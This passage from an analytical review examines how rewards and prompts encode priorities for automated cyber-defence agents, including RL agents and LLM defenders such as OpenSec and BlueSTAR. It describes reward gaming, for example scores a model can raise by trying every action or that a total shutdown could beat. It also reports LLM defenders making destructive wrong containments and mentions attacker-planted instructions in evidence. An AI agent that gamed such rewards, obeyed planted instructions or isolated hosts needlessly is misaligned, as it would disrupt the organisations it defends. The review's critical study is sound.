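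| 61 | −9,248 / 0.63 | −2,358 / 0.61 | −4,332 / 0.32 | −17,074 / 0.08 | −2,938 / 0.61 |

With confidentiality as the objective, the adaptive agent roughly halved the harm at every size, but it lost 55% to 87% more points on the rest of the network. When the attacker ignored the three servers, it lost almost nothing extra, scoring −731 on 16 hosts compared with −729 for the original agent. Keeping α at 1 throughout gave a score of −2,964.

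Mujtaba and colleagues call the adaptive method balanced and practical. That is hard to accept for availability, because on networks of 46 and 61 hosts the adaptive agent earned a lower reward than a defender that only monitors. Restore penalties can't explain this, since they total at most 500 points in a 500-step episode and the gap on 61 hosts is more than 7,800. The attacker must have done more damage to the other machines.

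The bonus-trained agents did better on both measures up to 31 hosts, but the method stopped working on larger networks. The agents chose an action that helped availability on 89% of steps with 16 hosts, 87% with 31, 6% with 46 and none with 61. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that on a larger network the bonus becomes too rare, or too small relative to the main reward, for the agent to learn from it. The comparison also favours the run-time method, because its designers specify which actions help, while a bonus-trained agent has to learn this.

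For confidentiality, the collapse did less harm than the share of helpful actions suggests. On 61 hosts, the bonus-trained agent chose helpful actions on only 6% of steps, but its resilience drop was 0.35, close to the adaptive agent's 0.32.

The resilience drop itself reflects someone's priorities. Following earlier work by Cadet and colleagues, it gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and integrity and availability 0.2 each. On 16 hosts, the adaptive agent scored 0.28 with confidentiality as its objective and 0.54 with integrity, although it protected two servers in both cases. The confidentiality agent leaves the front-end server exposed. That server counts towards integrity and availability, so its weight is 0.4. The integrity agent leaves the database exposed, which has a weight of 0.8. This two-to-one ratio accounts for nearly all of the difference in their scores.

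### An availability score that ignores downtime

The availability objective gives the defender credit for preventing or repairing an attack on one of the three servers, including by restoring a compromised server. Mujtaba and colleagues say that a restore interrupts service for one step, but they don't subtract that step from the availability score. Only the separate CAGE 2 reward penalises restores, and the alignment policy doesn't use that reward.

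A defender can keep a server online by removing the malicious process instead of rebuilding the machine. The score doesn't favour this option, because its penalties depend on the server and not on the action. The setting labelled "availability" therefore rewards protecting all three servers, regardless of the effect on their users. An agent could restore the authentication server every other step and still get a good score while people struggled to log in.

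Subtracting the outages the defender causes from its credit would correct this. If a restore took a server down for one step but ended an attack that would have lasted ten, the defender would earn nine steps of credit. It would lose one step of credit for restoring a healthy server.

### Rewards written by a language model

An organisation that struggles to choose reward values could describe what it wants in words. In a 2025 study, Mukherjee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 an expert's reward function for Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and asked how to make the defender more "proactive". The defender could deploy a decoy, remove one or do nothing. Each table cell gives the immediate reward, then the recurring one.

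| Action | Expert's reward | "Proactive", first version | "Proactive", second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 / 0 | −5 / −1 | −5 / −1 |
| Deploy a decoy | −20 / 0 | +20 / +2 | −5 / −0.5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 / 0 | −10 / −2 | −10 / 0 |

One adjective turned a 20-point penalty into a 20-point bonus. The researchers then asked for a version in which decoys were still penalised. In the new version, deploying a decoy carries the same immediate penalty as doing nothing and a lower recurring penalty, so the agent still loses fewer points by deploying one, even when nobody is attacking.

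The language model also wrote points for "stealthy" and "aggressive" attackers. With the stealthy points, agents trained on the second version held off the first Impact for at least 18 steps in 95% of episodes, compared with 13 steps for agents trained on the expert's reward. With the original attacker points, the expert's reward did better, at 15 steps compared with 11. Each figure comes from 50 episodes and so depends on the two or three fastest attacks.

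Mukherjee and colleagues' tests don't support their conclusion that a defender should switch to the second version when it meets a stealthy or aggressive attacker. The attacker followed the same script in every test, and only the points the defender lost for the attacker's actions changed.

These rewards don't measure service to users, and the word "proactive" doesn't specify how much downtime is acceptable. A better request would include the organisation's own loss figures.

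### Priorities as instructions

A language model can also act as the defender. It doesn't need a reward function designed for the particular network, so its priorities come from its general training and its instructions.

Castro and colleagues did not mention a reward in their prompts to the language models they tested in CAGE 4. The prompts told the models to act as a cybersecurity expert and explained each action, including how restoring a host or blocking traffic could disrupt users. The agent whose choices they studied, which ran on o3-mini, mostly deployed decoys and analysed hosts, and it avoided restoring them. The researchers suspect that their descriptions of the actions discouraged it from doing so. In an earlier trial without a definition of "remove", the model interpreted the action as disconnecting the host. The wording of a prompt can therefore act like a penalty on an action,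 without anyone having chosen the size of that penalty.

A team of only GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547 across several attackers, compared with −493 for a team trained by reinforcement learning. Against an attacker that concentrated on Impact, the language models did worse than no defence. These two-episode tests used models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Castro and colleagues suggest that rewriting the prompt could change a defender's strategy without retraining. This is plausible, but they compared prompt styles and did not test prompts with different priorities.

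Some instructions are too absolute to express a trade-off. The defender's prompt in *Synthetic APTs* (2026) includes the rule "All defensive actions must preserve system availability." Taken literally, this rule forbids the agent from isolating a server even while an attacker is copying its records.

*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) gives its language model more information, in a prompt that lists the assets that matter for confidentiality, integrity or availability and describes the benefit and disruption of each available action. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, works alongside fixed rules on networks of real machines. In one test, an attacker with a stolen password kept returning to a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins. The model isolated it, "accepting availability collateral to stop credential dumping of the entire domain".

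A manager can read that explanation and disagree with it, but can't do the same with the raw output of a PPO policy. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes requiring every agent to justify containment by its effects on data security, availability and business continuity. But an explanation doesn't quantify the trade-offs between these effects, and the stated reason may not be why the model acted. Two organisations could also grade the same answer differently.

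Clear priorities don't help if the model misreads the evidence. When Boboila and colleagues fed raw security logs to GPT-4o-mini in a dry run, 313 of its 469 proposed actions would have isolated the defender's own machine. When given a summary of the suspicious activity instead, the model proposed four actions, all correct.

### Weights in the scoring of language models

Boboila and colleagues put the organisation's priorities into their score, which at each moment is

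P × M × (1 − 0.2 × D)

P falls as the attacker gains access to more of the network, and D measures needless disruption by the defender. M is 1 minus a weighted sum of the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The researchers set the weights for each scenario, so that availability matters most for a power grid and confidentiality for file theft. If an attacker steals all the files and does nothing else, M falls to 0.2 when confidentiality has a weight of 0.8, but only to 0.8 when the weight is 0.2.

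The disruption term can lower the score by at most 20%, and it counts isolations and restarts only on machines where the attacker isn't present. A defender that isolated every machine before the attacker got in could therefore score about 0.8 throughout. BlueSTAR scored between 0.36 and 0.74 on six of its seven attacks, so a total shutdown could outscore it on all six. A hospital or a power company would need a much larger penalty for disruption.

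Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, report only how well their defenders stopped the attacker. On a simulated network of 1,010 hosts, a defender run entirely by Llama-3.3-70B held the attacker's impact rate to 0% of steps, compared with 15.2% for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The reward subtracts 10 points for isolating a healthy host, but the language model was not trained on it. The published results include neither the total reward nor the number of hosts isolated. The defender could isolate a host but could not reconnect it. Its success may come from well-placed decoys or from cutting people off for the rest of the episode.

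### Training language models on a reward

Developers can also use a reward to train a language model for incident response, and they again have to choose its values. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) presents an environment in which the model reads logs, alerts and emails and can isolate hosts, block domains or reset accounts. The reward gives 1 point for each correct containment action and subtracts 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a cap. It has no penalty for failing to contain an attack. It also adds points for identifying what happened, and deducts points for each step taken and for obeying instructions that the attacker has planted in the evidence.

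Barnes explains that isolating the wrong server can take production down, so wrong actions should carry more than a small penalty. But with these values, a containment action is worthwhile whenever it is more than one-third likely to be right. If an organisation considered a wrong isolation ten times as bad as a correct one is good, it would want the agent to be at least 91% sure before isolating a server. The cap weakens the deterrent further, since wrong actions lose no more points once it is reached.

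Barnes used the reward to score four existing models, none of them trained on it, over 40 incidents each.

| Model | Average reward | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% |

Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest mistakes but got the lowest reward. Barnes acknowledges that a model can earn a high reward by trying every action, and argues against using the total reward to decide whether a model is ready for deployment. He plans to penalise missed attacks later in training, once a model has learned to choose the right targets.

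*Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) trains a containment agent on a reward meant to reflect a security team's priorities, then reports the cost of each decision as the negative of that reward. A low cost shows that the agent has learned the chosen values, but a team with other priorities would have to recalculate the cost.

There is little evidence yet on how far training can instil such priorities in a language model. In a preliminary run, Barnes trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the OpenSec reward. Afterwards it took a correct containment action in 47.5% of incidents and a wrong one in 70%. He doesn't regard this as a clear improvement on Sonnet 4.5, and suggests showing the model examples of good responses before training it on the reward.
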